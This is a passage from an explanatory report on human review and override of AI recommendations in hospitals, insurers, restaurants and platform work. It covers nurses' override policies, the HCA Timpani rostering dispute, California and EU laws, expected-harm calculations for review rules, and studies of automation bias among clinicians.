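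The template also requires staff to record when and how AI informed a clinical decision. KHI supplies sample wording, in which the attending physician made the decision "independently" and the AI output was one input among several. That would be accurate for the dopamine order in Henderson, but misleading for Beebe's blood test, which she carried out because the protocol required it. If a hospital inserts the same sentence in every record, that sentence may later serve as evidence that a clinician chose freely when she did not. Staff should be able to write that they followed a required protocol but disagreed with it.

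The template prohibits retaliation against anyone who in good faith reports a breach of the policy, such as a colleague typing patient records into a public chatbot. A nurse who overrides an alert has not reported a breach, so she has to rely on the words "without penalty" in the override clause.

Those words make no exception for carelessness, so read literally they protect a nurse who dismisses every alert unread as well as one who examines the patient first. A hospital is unlikely to apply them literally, because the same policy holds clinicians fully accountable for decisions informed by AI. Staff are therefore left unsure how much protection they have. A clearer rule would protect any override that was reasonable given what the person knew at the time, even if the software later proved right.

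The rule Beebe described depended on the outcome instead. Suppose a nurse carefully examines ten patients and overrides a sepsis alert for each, and each alert has a 90% chance of being false. On average, one of the ten patients will have sepsis. Under this rule she faces discipline for that patient, although she was equally careful with all ten. She can avoid this risk only by following alerts she believes are false.

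Penalties can also be informal. TechTarget reports that 51% of nurses in the Black Book poll said their hospitals used AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching. A ban on written warnings for overrides will not reassure nurses much if their "alert compliance" still appears in an annual review.

### Rosters at HCA hospitals

An override policy is of little use to staff who cannot find anyone to carry it out. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, begins with a nurse called Susan arriving for a shift she had asked not to work. She has spent the week looking for someone on staff who could override the scheduling system and has found nobody. Susan is a fictional composite of several nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the complaint but isn't evidence for it.

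El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, developed the software, Timpani, with the data firm Palantir and uses it in more than 130 hospitals. Timpani forecasts how many patients will need care and plans staffing 30 days ahead, taking nurses' preferences into account.

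Nurses told the researchers that Timpani had assigned them six shifts in a row and had ignored requests for days off. In one case it left an intensive care shift badly understaffed. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said nobody at his hospital could change a published roster. He said a team in Nashville controlled the schedule, and nurses could reach it only through the Timpani app.

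HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. It also said that comments from 16 union-affiliated people were not a reasonable way to measure the software's effects. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, which campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. The researchers accept that they cannot tell how common these experiences are. HCA employs about 100,000 nurses, so even several hundred cases like Luke's would involve a small share of them.

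Luke and HCA could both be right. A nursing leader may have permission to change the roster without the ward's nurses knowing, or may hesitate to use that permission because extra staff would exceed the ward's budget. HCA could answer much of the question by publishing, from its own records, how often local managers at each hospital changed a roster, how many requests they refused and how long nurses waited for a reply.

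HCA also said its staff receive 98% of their shift preferences and can swap shifts through the app. If that means 98% of shifts, a nurse who works 150 shifts a year would have three she did not want. This is a good average, but an override matters most for those three shifts, one of which might be the sixth in a row. Meeting nurses' preferences also doesn't guarantee that a ward has enough staff, because everyone can get the shifts they asked for on a ward that is two nurses short.

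The dispute has since become part of a wider labour conflict. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that the union represents more than 10,000 nurses at 20 HCA facilities, 18 of which were starting contract negotiations. A union leader said the app was reducing staffing and "incorrectly disciplining nurses". She gave no details of the discipline, so it's unclear whether the software itself issued warnings or managers acted on its data.

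Nurses protested in Tampa in early December. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) cites a union survey of 256 users of the scheduling software Timpani, in which nurses linked it to shifts with too few staff or the wrong mix of skills. An emergency nurse in Sarasota said that Timpani scheduled agency staff for partial shifts at quiet times and left gaps at busy ones, and that the nurses there push back a lot. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds faster and prevents deaths.

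The survey comes from one side of a negotiation and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Timpani caused the shortages. Hospitals were short of nurses before they had scheduling software. The nurse's complaint about partial shifts is easier to check, because HCA could compare the times of those shifts with hourly patient arrivals.

### Blame for following and blame for refusing

If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, the hospital could have argued that a trained nurse saw the catheter and should have refused. If he had refused, no doctor had overheard, and she had died of sepsis that fluids would have treated, the hospital could have argued that the software had flagged her and the protocol was clear.

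In the Kansas template, KHI's alert module requires staff to file an incident report if an alert may have contributed to harm or if a failure to act on one contributed to it. Hospitals need both kinds of report to learn from mistakes. But the template also leaves clinicians fully accountable for decisions informed by AI, so either kind of report may lead to the clinician being held responsible. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

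The software company has less at stake under these documents. The contract terms that KHI lists for vendors cover patient data, audits and prompt notice of system failures, but not who pays if a wrong recommendation injures someone. A hospital can negotiate liability separately, and is far better placed to do so than a nurse.

In a negligence claim, a court generally considers what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same position. A nurse may look careless by that standard if she ignores a protocol, or if she follows it despite clear evidence that it will hurt the patient. The hospital that employs her and wrote the protocol can also be at fault, even if she made a mistake.

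Simple arithmetic shows how the threat of blame can affect decisions. Let *p* be the chance, in the nurse's view, that a recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the penalty she expects for following a wrong recommendation, and *R* the penalty for rejecting a right one. Her expected penalty is *pF* if she follows it and (1 − *p*)*R* if she rejects it. Rejecting it is safer for her only when:

*p* > *R* ÷ (*F* + *R*)

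A nurse may be penalized for wrongly overriding the software's recommendation or for following one that is wrong. If the two penalties are equal, she is better off rejecting any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is four times as large, she is better off rejecting a recommendation only when she is more than 80% sure it is wrong. A nurse who is 75% sure would then protect herself by following it.

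Beebe's position was more extreme. The protocol covered her if she followed a false alert, so *F* was close to zero. Nurses in that position should override less often, which lowers the false override rate but also the catch rate. The calculation leaves out conscience. Hart shows that some nurses will refuse an order whatever the penalty, but a hospital shouldn't depend on their doing so.

The penalties can differ because the harms to patients differ. Missing sepsis can be fatal, while an unnecessary blood test usually does little harm, so it makes sense to do the test after a sepsis alert even when the alert is probably false. For a dialysis patient, however, either giving or withholding fluids wrongly could be fatal. A fair policy would require strong grounds to skip the test but much weaker grounds to delay the fluids until a doctor arrives. A hospital with one rule for the whole protocol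 can't make that distinction.

### California's vetoed bill

California's governor vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. The bill would have given workers a right to override AI recommendations without retaliation. It would also have barred the defence that a worker had failed to override the software.

The bill's ban on retaliation would have made it less risky for staff to reject a recommendation, and its limit on legal defences would have applied when staff followed a wrong one. If Hart had given the fluids, a hospital under such a law could not have defended itself by arguing that he should have refused.

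The argument for holding the employer liable is that it has more control than the nurse. It chooses the software, writes the protocol and decides how many patients each nurse has. If it could shift liability to the nurse because "a human makes the final decision", it would have less reason to fix a tool that was often wrong.

An employer could object that some workers are careless. Suppose a hospital has trained its staff well, shown them the evidence behind an alert and given them time to check it, and a nurse still follows an obviously wrong recommendation. Her failure to override is then part of what caused the injury, and barring the hospital from using that failure as a defence would stop it from relying on a relevant fact. A narrower law could allow the defence only if the employer proved that the worker had the authority, information and time to override. Such a law would also give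 hospitals a reason to make sure their override policies work in practice.

The ban on retaliation raises a similar problem. If it protects every override, a manager can't act against someone who dismisses alerts unread. If it protects only reasonable overrides, workers may have to prove that theirs were reasonable, and fear of that may deter them from overriding. One compromise is to presume that an override was reasonable unless the employer shows otherwise.

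Members of Congress have proposed a Right to Override Act. Such a law differs from one that requires a person to make or check a decision, because a hospital can require a nurse to review every alert and still punish her for disagreeing with one.

Nurses can also win protection through their contracts. Scientific American reports that Beebe, a union representative, used a clause in her union's contract to request a formal discussion with managers before the BioButton arrived. The clause let nurses ask questions but gave them no veto. In the HCA negotiations, the union could ask for something more specific, such as the name of a manager at each hospital who can change the roster on any shift.

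### A restaurant shift manager's authority

A restaurant shift manager can face the same problem as Luke when head office generates the roster or the stock order. She sees that Friday's shift is a cook short, but the person who can add one works in another city. A nurse who refuses an instruction can cite a professional licence and duties to patients, but a shift manager's authority over a roster comes almost entirely from her employer. If the company doesn't put that authority in writing, she may not have any.

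The stakes are usually lower in food service, where a bad stock order costs money and a bad roster means slow service and tired staff. A manager can still be blamed whether she overrides a recommendation or accepts it. If she raises an order and the food spoils, the waste appears in her restaurant's figures. If she accepts an order that is too small, the lost sales may go unrecorded. Because the waste is more visible, it is likely to bring more blame, so she has a reason to accept small orders even when she expects a busy night.

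A chain can deal with this by writing down who decides and what happens if that person can't be reached. The rules below are for an invented chain, and the amounts are examples.

| Decision | Who may override | If that person does not answer within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Change a suggested stock order by up to $300 | Shift manager | The assistant manager decides |
| Change a stock order by more than $300 | Area manager | The shift manager orders enough to last until the next delivery |
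| Replace a worker who is absent | Shift manager | The assistant manager decides |
| Add a worker to today's roster | Area manager | The shift manager may add one person for this shift |
| Sell food after a temperature alert | Food safety manager | Staff keep the food off sale |

Most of these rules pass authority to someone in the restaurant when the first person can't be reached. The temperature rule does not, because a shift manager under pressure to serve customers may be tempted to sell unsafe food. Any worker should be able to take food off sale, but only someone with the right training should be able to put it back.

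A hospital kitchen can apply the same rule to a tray with an allergy flag. The catering worker may hold any tray that worries her, even if the software has cleared it, but she can't release a flagged tray until a dietitian or nurse approves it. If neither answers, she sends a plain meal from a list the dietitian has already approved for patients with that allergy.

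## When review or override should be mandatory

When overriding is optional, whoever is on shift decides, and a tired or hurried person may let a bad recommendation through. Organisations should therefore require a check on some recommendations and forbid staff to follow others.

Mandatory review means that a person must check a recommendation before it takes effect, but may then approve or reject it. A hospital might, for example, require a pharmacist to check every suggested dose for a newborn. Mandatory override means that staff must reject a recommendation when a stated condition holds, even if the recommendation looks reasonable. The hospital might also require staff to reject any dose calculated from a weight they know is wrong.

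Mandatory review depends on the reviewer noticing the error. A mandatory override rule requires staff to reject the recommendation whenever a set condition is met, so a badly chosen condition makes them repeatedly reject good advice. Such a rule works best when staff can check the condition quickly and the condition nearly always means that the recommendation is wrong. The rule also has to specify what staff should do instead.

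### What should trigger a rule

A wrong input is a clear case for mandatory override. Suppose a child weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kg, and someone enters 44 in the kilogram field. For a drug given at 15 mg per kilogram, the software recommends 660 mg instead of 300 mg. Anyone who spots the mistake should have to stop the dose, correct the weight and rerun the calculation. If the hospital required only a review, a hurried doctor could still approve 660 mg.

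A missing input is harder to judge because many scores still work without one. The software can try the highest and lowest plausible values for the missing input to see whether the recommendation changes. Suppose a patient has a sepsis score of 0.40 without a blood test, and the alert threshold is 0.60. If a bad result could raise the score to 0.70, a nurse should review the patient. If it could only raise the score to 0.45, the missing test wouldn't change the recommendation. The same method works for stock orders. In the burger patty example, leaving out the 18 boxes already on their way would raise the suggested order from 40 to 58, so the manager should check for missing deliveries before accepting it.

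Review should be mandatory when a patient is unlike those the software was tested on, because nobody knows how often it is wrong for such patients. Override should not be mandatory, because the software may still be right and its advice useful. KHI advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they have tested a tool on comparable patients and care settings, and to record the answer even if it is "not tested". A hospital can use that answer to decide which recommendations need review. For example, if the vendor tested a score only on adults, a clinician would review every recommendation for a child.

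In a small rural hospital, nearly every patient may differ from the patients the tool was tested on. The trigger would apply to almost all of them, and the hospital has to decide whether to use the tool at all. KHI notes that many such hospitals can't afford their own validation studies. If they use the tool anyway, reviewing every case for the first few months would at least give them a local record of its mistakes.

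The reviewer may also need information that the software lacked. KHI gives the example of a model that predicts missed appointments without data on travel. Neither the model nor a reviewer who reads the same record can distinguish a patient who chose not to come from one who had no transport. The reviewer has to phone the patient to find out, so the review rule should require that call.

Override should usually be mandatory when a recommendation conflicts with a safety limit set outside the software, such as a maximum dose in the hospital's drug policy or a critical limit in a food safety plan. Some limits have known exceptions, such as the daily methotrexate that certain cancer patients need. For these limits, the rule should name someone who can approve an exception.

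Severe or irreversible consequences justify a review even when nothing suggests an error. Software that recommends moving patients out of intensive care might be right 95 times in 100, but the other five patients could die. Severity alone can't justify mandatory override. Rejecting the recommendation may be just as dangerous, as Hart's dialysis patient showed, so someone has to compare the two harms.

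### How sure staff need to be

The formula for a nurse's expected penalties also works for harm to patients or customers. *F* is now the harm of following a wrong recommendation and *R* the harm of rejecting a right one, while *p* is still the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Overriding does less harm when *pF* exceeds (1 − *p*)*R*, and adding *pR* to both sides gives the threshold:

*p* > *R* ÷ (*F* + *R*)

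The numbers in this and the following calculations are invented. Suppose *F* is 50 and *R* is 10. The threshold is 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17. If *p* is 0.1, the expected harm is 5 units from following the recommendation and 9 from overriding it, so staff should follow it. If *p* is 0.6, the expected harm is 30 units from following and 4 from overriding, so they should override it.

Staff should therefore override some recommendations that are probably right. At *p* = 0.2, the software has an 80% chance of being right, but the expected harm is 10 units from following it and 8 from overriding it. Overriding may still feel wrong to a nurse, especially if she expects blame for a mistaken override. Under the fourfold penalty in the earlier example, following the software is safer for her until *p* reaches 0.8, but it is worse for her patient than overriding once *p* exceeds 0.17.

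A nurse can't estimate *p* to two decimal places at the bedside, but a hospital committee can estimate it for a group of cases, such as recommendations made without a recent blood test, by checking how often past ones were wrong. The committee must also guess at the harms, so it should try a range of values. If *R* could be anywhere from 5 to 20, the threshold lies between 0.09 and 0.29. A group with *p* = 0.6 is above that range, while a group with *p* = 0.1 could be above or below the threshold, depending on *R*.

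Even a group above the threshold may not need mandatory override. If 60% of its recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who can tell the right ones from the wrong ones will do better than a rule that rejects them all. Mandatory override makes sense when nearly all the recommendations are wrong, or when staff have no time or means to tell which are right.

The formula overstates the benefit of an override when the replacement is also poor, because it assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation prevents all the harm. For example, a doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong one.

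### What mandatory review is worth

Suppose that without a review, the recommendation takes effect automatically. A reviewer prevents harm by catching wrong recommendations and causes harm by rejecting correct ones. If *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the average benefit per case is:

*pcF* − (1 − *p*)*fR*

The table applies this to 1,000 cases with the same invented harms and *p* = 0.1, so 100 recommendations are wrong and 900 are right.

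| | Careful reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| False override rate | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 70 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 90 |
| Harm prevented | 3,500 | 500 |
| Harm caused | 450 | 900 |
| Net benefit per case | 3.05 | −0.4 |

The careful reviewer saves 3.05 units per case before the cost of her time. Her review is still worthwhile if it costs 1 unit in wages and delay, but not if it costs 4. The weak reviewer does harm even if his time costs nothing. He rejects the same share of right and wrong recommendations, so his choices are no better than random.

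A careful reviewer can also do more harm than good if the software is very accurate. If the software's error rate *p* is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same reviewer prevents 0.35 units of harm per case and causes about 0.5. Her reviews break even at an error rate of about 1.4%. A hospital that improves its software should therefore recalculate whether review is still useful.

### Critical limits in the kitchen

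The FDA's Food Code is a model set of rules for restaurants, shops and institutional kitchens, which state and local authorities can adopt as law. With some exceptions, it requires kitchens to hold perishable cold food at 41°F (5°C) or below and hot food at 135°F (57°C) or above. Under a hazard analysis plan, a business identifies the steps at which it can control a hazard, sets a critical limit for each, and decides in advance what staff must do when food doesn't meet the limit.

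Suppose a sensor in a walk-in refrigerator reads 38°F and the software marks the food as safe, but a cook measures 48°F in a tray of cooked chicken with a probe thermometer. Both readings may be accurate, because many sensors measure the air, and chicken that went in warm can stay warm for hours. The cook must override the software and take the chicken off sale. She can test the probe in ice water, where it should read about 32°F, but the chicken must stay off sale during the test.

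If the probe is accurate, she needs to know how long the chicken has been too warm. She can't find that out from the sensor's log, because the sensor showed 38°F while the chicken was at 48°F. The Food Code lets kitchens keep some food without temperature control, usually for up to four hours, but only if they have written procedures and mark the food with the time. A kitchen that did neither can't use the four-hour allowance afterwards, so it should throw the chicken away.

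The threshold formula supports this strict rule. If serving unsafe chicken does 100 times as much harm as wasting safe chicken, staff should reject the software's "safe" rating when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. With a probe reading of 48°F, no cook can be 99% sure that the chicken is safe.

Federal hazard analysis rules for seafood processors combine mandatory override with mandatory review. If fish falls outside a critical limit and the processor has no suitable plan for that situation, it must set the fish aside. Someone with adequate training or experience must then judge whether the fish is fit to sell. The temperature rule for the invented restaurant chain works the same way.

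The readings can also conflict the other way. If the sensor shows 46°F and the software recommends throwing everything out, but the probe shows 39°F, the chicken may be fine. The manager should probe food on several shelves before overriding the recommendation, because one cold tray doesn't mean the milk by the door is safe.

### A meal that conflicts with an allergy

Suppose a patient's record lists a sesame allergy. The hospital kitchen has switched to a flatbread that contains sesame, but nobody has updated the ingredient list in the diet-order software, so the software clears the patient's tray. A catering worker who sees sesame listed on the flatbread packet should have to hold the tray.

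Mandatory override suits this case because the reaction could kill the patient, and comparing a label with a recorded allergy takes seconds and requires no medical knowledge. Removing the bread isn't enough, since seeds may have fallen into the other food, so the kitchen has to prepare a new tray. It also has to find every other tray with that flatbread, because the system, with sesame missing from its ingredient data, will have cleared it for every patient with a sesame allergy.

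Some allergy records are wrong. A patient with a recorded sesame allergy may say that she eats hummus every week, and she may be right. The worker still has to hold the tray until a clinician corrects the record, because the worker can't tell whether the record is outdated or the patient is confused or unaware that hummus contains sesame. The delay usually does little harm if the kitchen sends a safe meal promptly. But a patient with diabetes who has just taken insulin may need to eat at once, so the kitchen should have replacement meals ready before it adopts this rule.

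### Laws on insurers and clinical decisions

California requires a human decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based wholly or partly on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

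Suppose a hospital asks an insurer to cover tube feeding at home, and the insurer's software marks the request as unnecessary. A professional at the insurer must make the decision within five business days of receiving the necessary information, or within 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and immediate danger. If the insurer refuses, its letter to the hospital must name the professional responsible and give a phone number. The law sets no minimum time for considering a case, so a doctor could agree with the software after a few seconds. But the name on each refusal would help a regulator find a doctor who refused hundreds of requests in a day.

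The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) compares similar laws that several other states have passed with different wording. In Nebraska, an algorithm can't be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Texas bars insurers from using automated systems to make an adverse decision, even in part, but allows them for administrative support and fraud detection. Nebraska's wording lets insurers rely on software the most, because they can add one other reason for a denial and still rely heavily on the algorithm.

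These laws apply to insurers. For hospitals and clinics, California considered a strict review requirement and then adopted a weaker one. The April 2026 version of the bill, AB 1979, would have barred clinical decisions based solely on decision support software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill would also have required a licensed professional to use independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on the software's output.

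The governor signed a softer version on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent judgement. It also forbids them to let AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. It will still allow a doctor to accept a recommendation without checking it, provided the hospital has left her free to reject it. Unlike the bill the governor vetoed that day, the clinical part of the law does not ban retaliation.

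### Laws on firing, oversight and couriers

Another California law signed on 30 September 2026 limits how employers use software to discipline or fire workers. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

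The law therefore requires review and, in some cases, override. Suppose a restaurant chain's software recommends firing a cashier for slow service. The manager checks the records and finds that the till was broken for two of the shifts. The score is misleading, so the manager must not use it, though the chain could still fire the cashier based on other evidence. A hospital would have to make the same check before disciplining a nurse based on a software performance score.

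The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers may dispute when the review is necessary. A chain could claim that the score was only one factor among several. But once a worker shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large chain could easily afford, though courts can order other remedies.

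The EU's AI Act is broader, covering AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment and some in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, employers and other users must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

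Neither article requires a person to check every recommendation. Article 14 comes closest by requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. A hospital using a high-risk sepsis alert system would have to assign a competent person to oversee it and let that person override it, but the hospital could decide which alerts the person checks. Software that only suggests how much chicken to order would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

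These duties do not yet apply because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. They will apply to systems used in employment from 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Delivery couriers in the EU should get more specific protection sooner. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps, including the self-employed. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also give the staff who oversee their software the authority to override it, and may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding it.

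Suppose a faulty location signal makes a courier appear to have stolen a meal, and the app recommends closing his account. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person at the company must make the decision. If that person closes the account, the courier can ask for a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until his country does so, the courier generally can't enforce these rights against a private company.

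### The objection that review becomes a formality

If software is usually right, a person who has to check all its output may stop paying attention. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is checking the AI. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues there is no evidence that such oversight works.

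Evidence from individual workplaces is less bleak. In the Seoul study, doctors rejected nearly all the wrong alerts, although the researchers had chosen alerts that doctors often overrode. People can clearly reject bad recommendations, but that doesn't show that a law or policy requiring review would make them do it well, especially when most recommendations are good.

A heavy workload can make mandatory review ineffective. A pharmacist who has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If checking one properly takes five minutes, she has time for only 96 and must sign off the other 304 without a proper check. Those sign-offs can do harm, because a doctor who sees "reviewed by pharmacist" may check the order less carefully.

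The usual reply is to review fewer, well-chosen cases. Suppose the hospital reviews only cases that meet one of its triggers. Of the 1,000 invented cases in the earlier calculation, 200 meet a trigger, including 80 of the 100 with wrong recommendations. The careful reviewer prevents 2,800 units of harm and causes 60, a net benefit of 2,740. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would bring a net benefit of 3,050, so the hospital gets about 90% of the benefit with one-fifth of the reviews. If we subtract 1 unit for each review, targeted review has the larger net benefit, at 2,540 units against 2,050.

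This calculation assumes that she is as careful with 1,000 cases as with fewer. If the extra work cut her catch rate from 0.7 to 0.5, universal review would bring only 2,050 units before costs. Targeted review would then be better even if her time were free.

California's lawmakers also narrowed their rules on automated decisions at work. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025, and HR Dive reports that he objected to notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as firing, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The narrower law focuses on decisions that can lead to workers losing their jobs and leaves out rosters, which affect far more workers every week.

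Targeted review can still miss errors. In the example, 20 wrong recommendations meet no trigger, so nobody is required to look at them. They may be the hardest to find, because their inputs are complete and the patients resemble those in the software's tests. A hospital should therefore also review a random sample of the remaining cases. A sample of 40 from those 800 would contain only one wrong recommendation on average, so the hospital would need to collect samples for months before it could estimate the error rate reliably.

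Triggers also tend to multiply, because adding one after an accident is easier than removing one later. The hospital should record how often reviewers find a wrong recommendation in the cases each trigger flags. If they find errors in only 1% of those cases, even the careful reviewer does more harm than good, and the hospital should drop the trigger unless the possible harm from an error is much greater than in this example.

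A hospital kitchen that sends out 300 lunches could require a dietitian to check the 45 trays for patients with recorded allergies or swallowing problems, and a supervisor to check ten others at random. At two minutes a tray, the dietitian would need an hour and a half, so the kitchen would have to start those trays first or divide them between two people.

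## How well clinicians catch wrong recommendations, and what training changes

The earlier calculation used an invented figure of 70% for the share of wrong recommendations a careful reviewer catches. Researchers test real clinicians by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. The results vary widely. Doctors in one recent experiment rejected at least two-thirds of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own first diagnosis. In another, inexperienced radiologists answered incorrectly about four times in five when the software was wrong.

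### Pathologists who estimated twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked without AI, and two weeks later they saw the same images with an estimate from AI software.

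The researchers used a working model's own errors instead of planting them. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest. The researchers counted an expert's estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share.

The second round produced 560 assisted estimates. In 38 of them, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of 25% after seeing a wrong prediction. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the right side after seeing a correct one. By this count the software did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' average error also fell, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no time pressure. Both results can hold because the count includes only changes that cross 25%. If the true value is 60%,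 an improvement from 80% to 65% is not counted, while a change from 24% to 26% can count as an error if the true value is below 25%.

The denominator of the 7% includes all the images on which the software was right, and those on which the expert had been wrong from the start, so the 7% is not the share of wrong predictions that experts followed. The share of wrong predictions that experts caught could be well below 93%, because it would be calculated from the wrong predictions alone.

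Some of the 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful changes may have had nothing to do with the software. An expert who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later without any advice, and no group in the study looked at the images twice unaided to measure this. Practice may also explain part of the overall improvement, since everyone worked alone first.

Few experts copied the prediction. On average, they moved about halfway towards it from their first estimate, so an expert who began at 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would typically finish near 30%. If the true value was 20%, the prediction made her estimate worse, but a strict count would still record an override because her final estimate differed from the prediction.

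### Trained doctors with faulty advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested for automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult the software's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

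Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning across all six, against 84.9% for doctors with unaltered advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger for doctors who read the advice.

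Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that doctors with 20 hours of general instruction were still vulnerable to errors when half the cases contained one. Errors should be much rarer in software that a hospital has tested, which could make them harder to catch.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the same team tried changing what doctors see. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models.

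The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could be trivial, or about as large as the harm in the first trial. The doctors saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside an experiment. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models were unlikely to repeat them. But language models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and the light would then be green when the advice was wrong.

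### Earlier experiments, and the trouble with explanations

An influential experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 found much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms each group rated correctly.

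| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested only with correct suggestions would have missed the difference between them. The run of ten correct suggestions probably made the later errors more persuasive. It also resembles real work, where a new system may perform well for weeks before staff see its first serious mistake.

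In a larger experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions were systematically biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Those predictions cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. The drop was 9.1 points when the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, but the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

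*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a later review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A highlighted area of lung can show a doctor where to look, but she still has to judge whether it shows pneumonia. She could more easily check a missing or corrupted input, and the FDA recommends that software flag these.

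People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate regardless of its label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a willingness to accept any plausible suggestion, and a course that teaches only about software would not address that.

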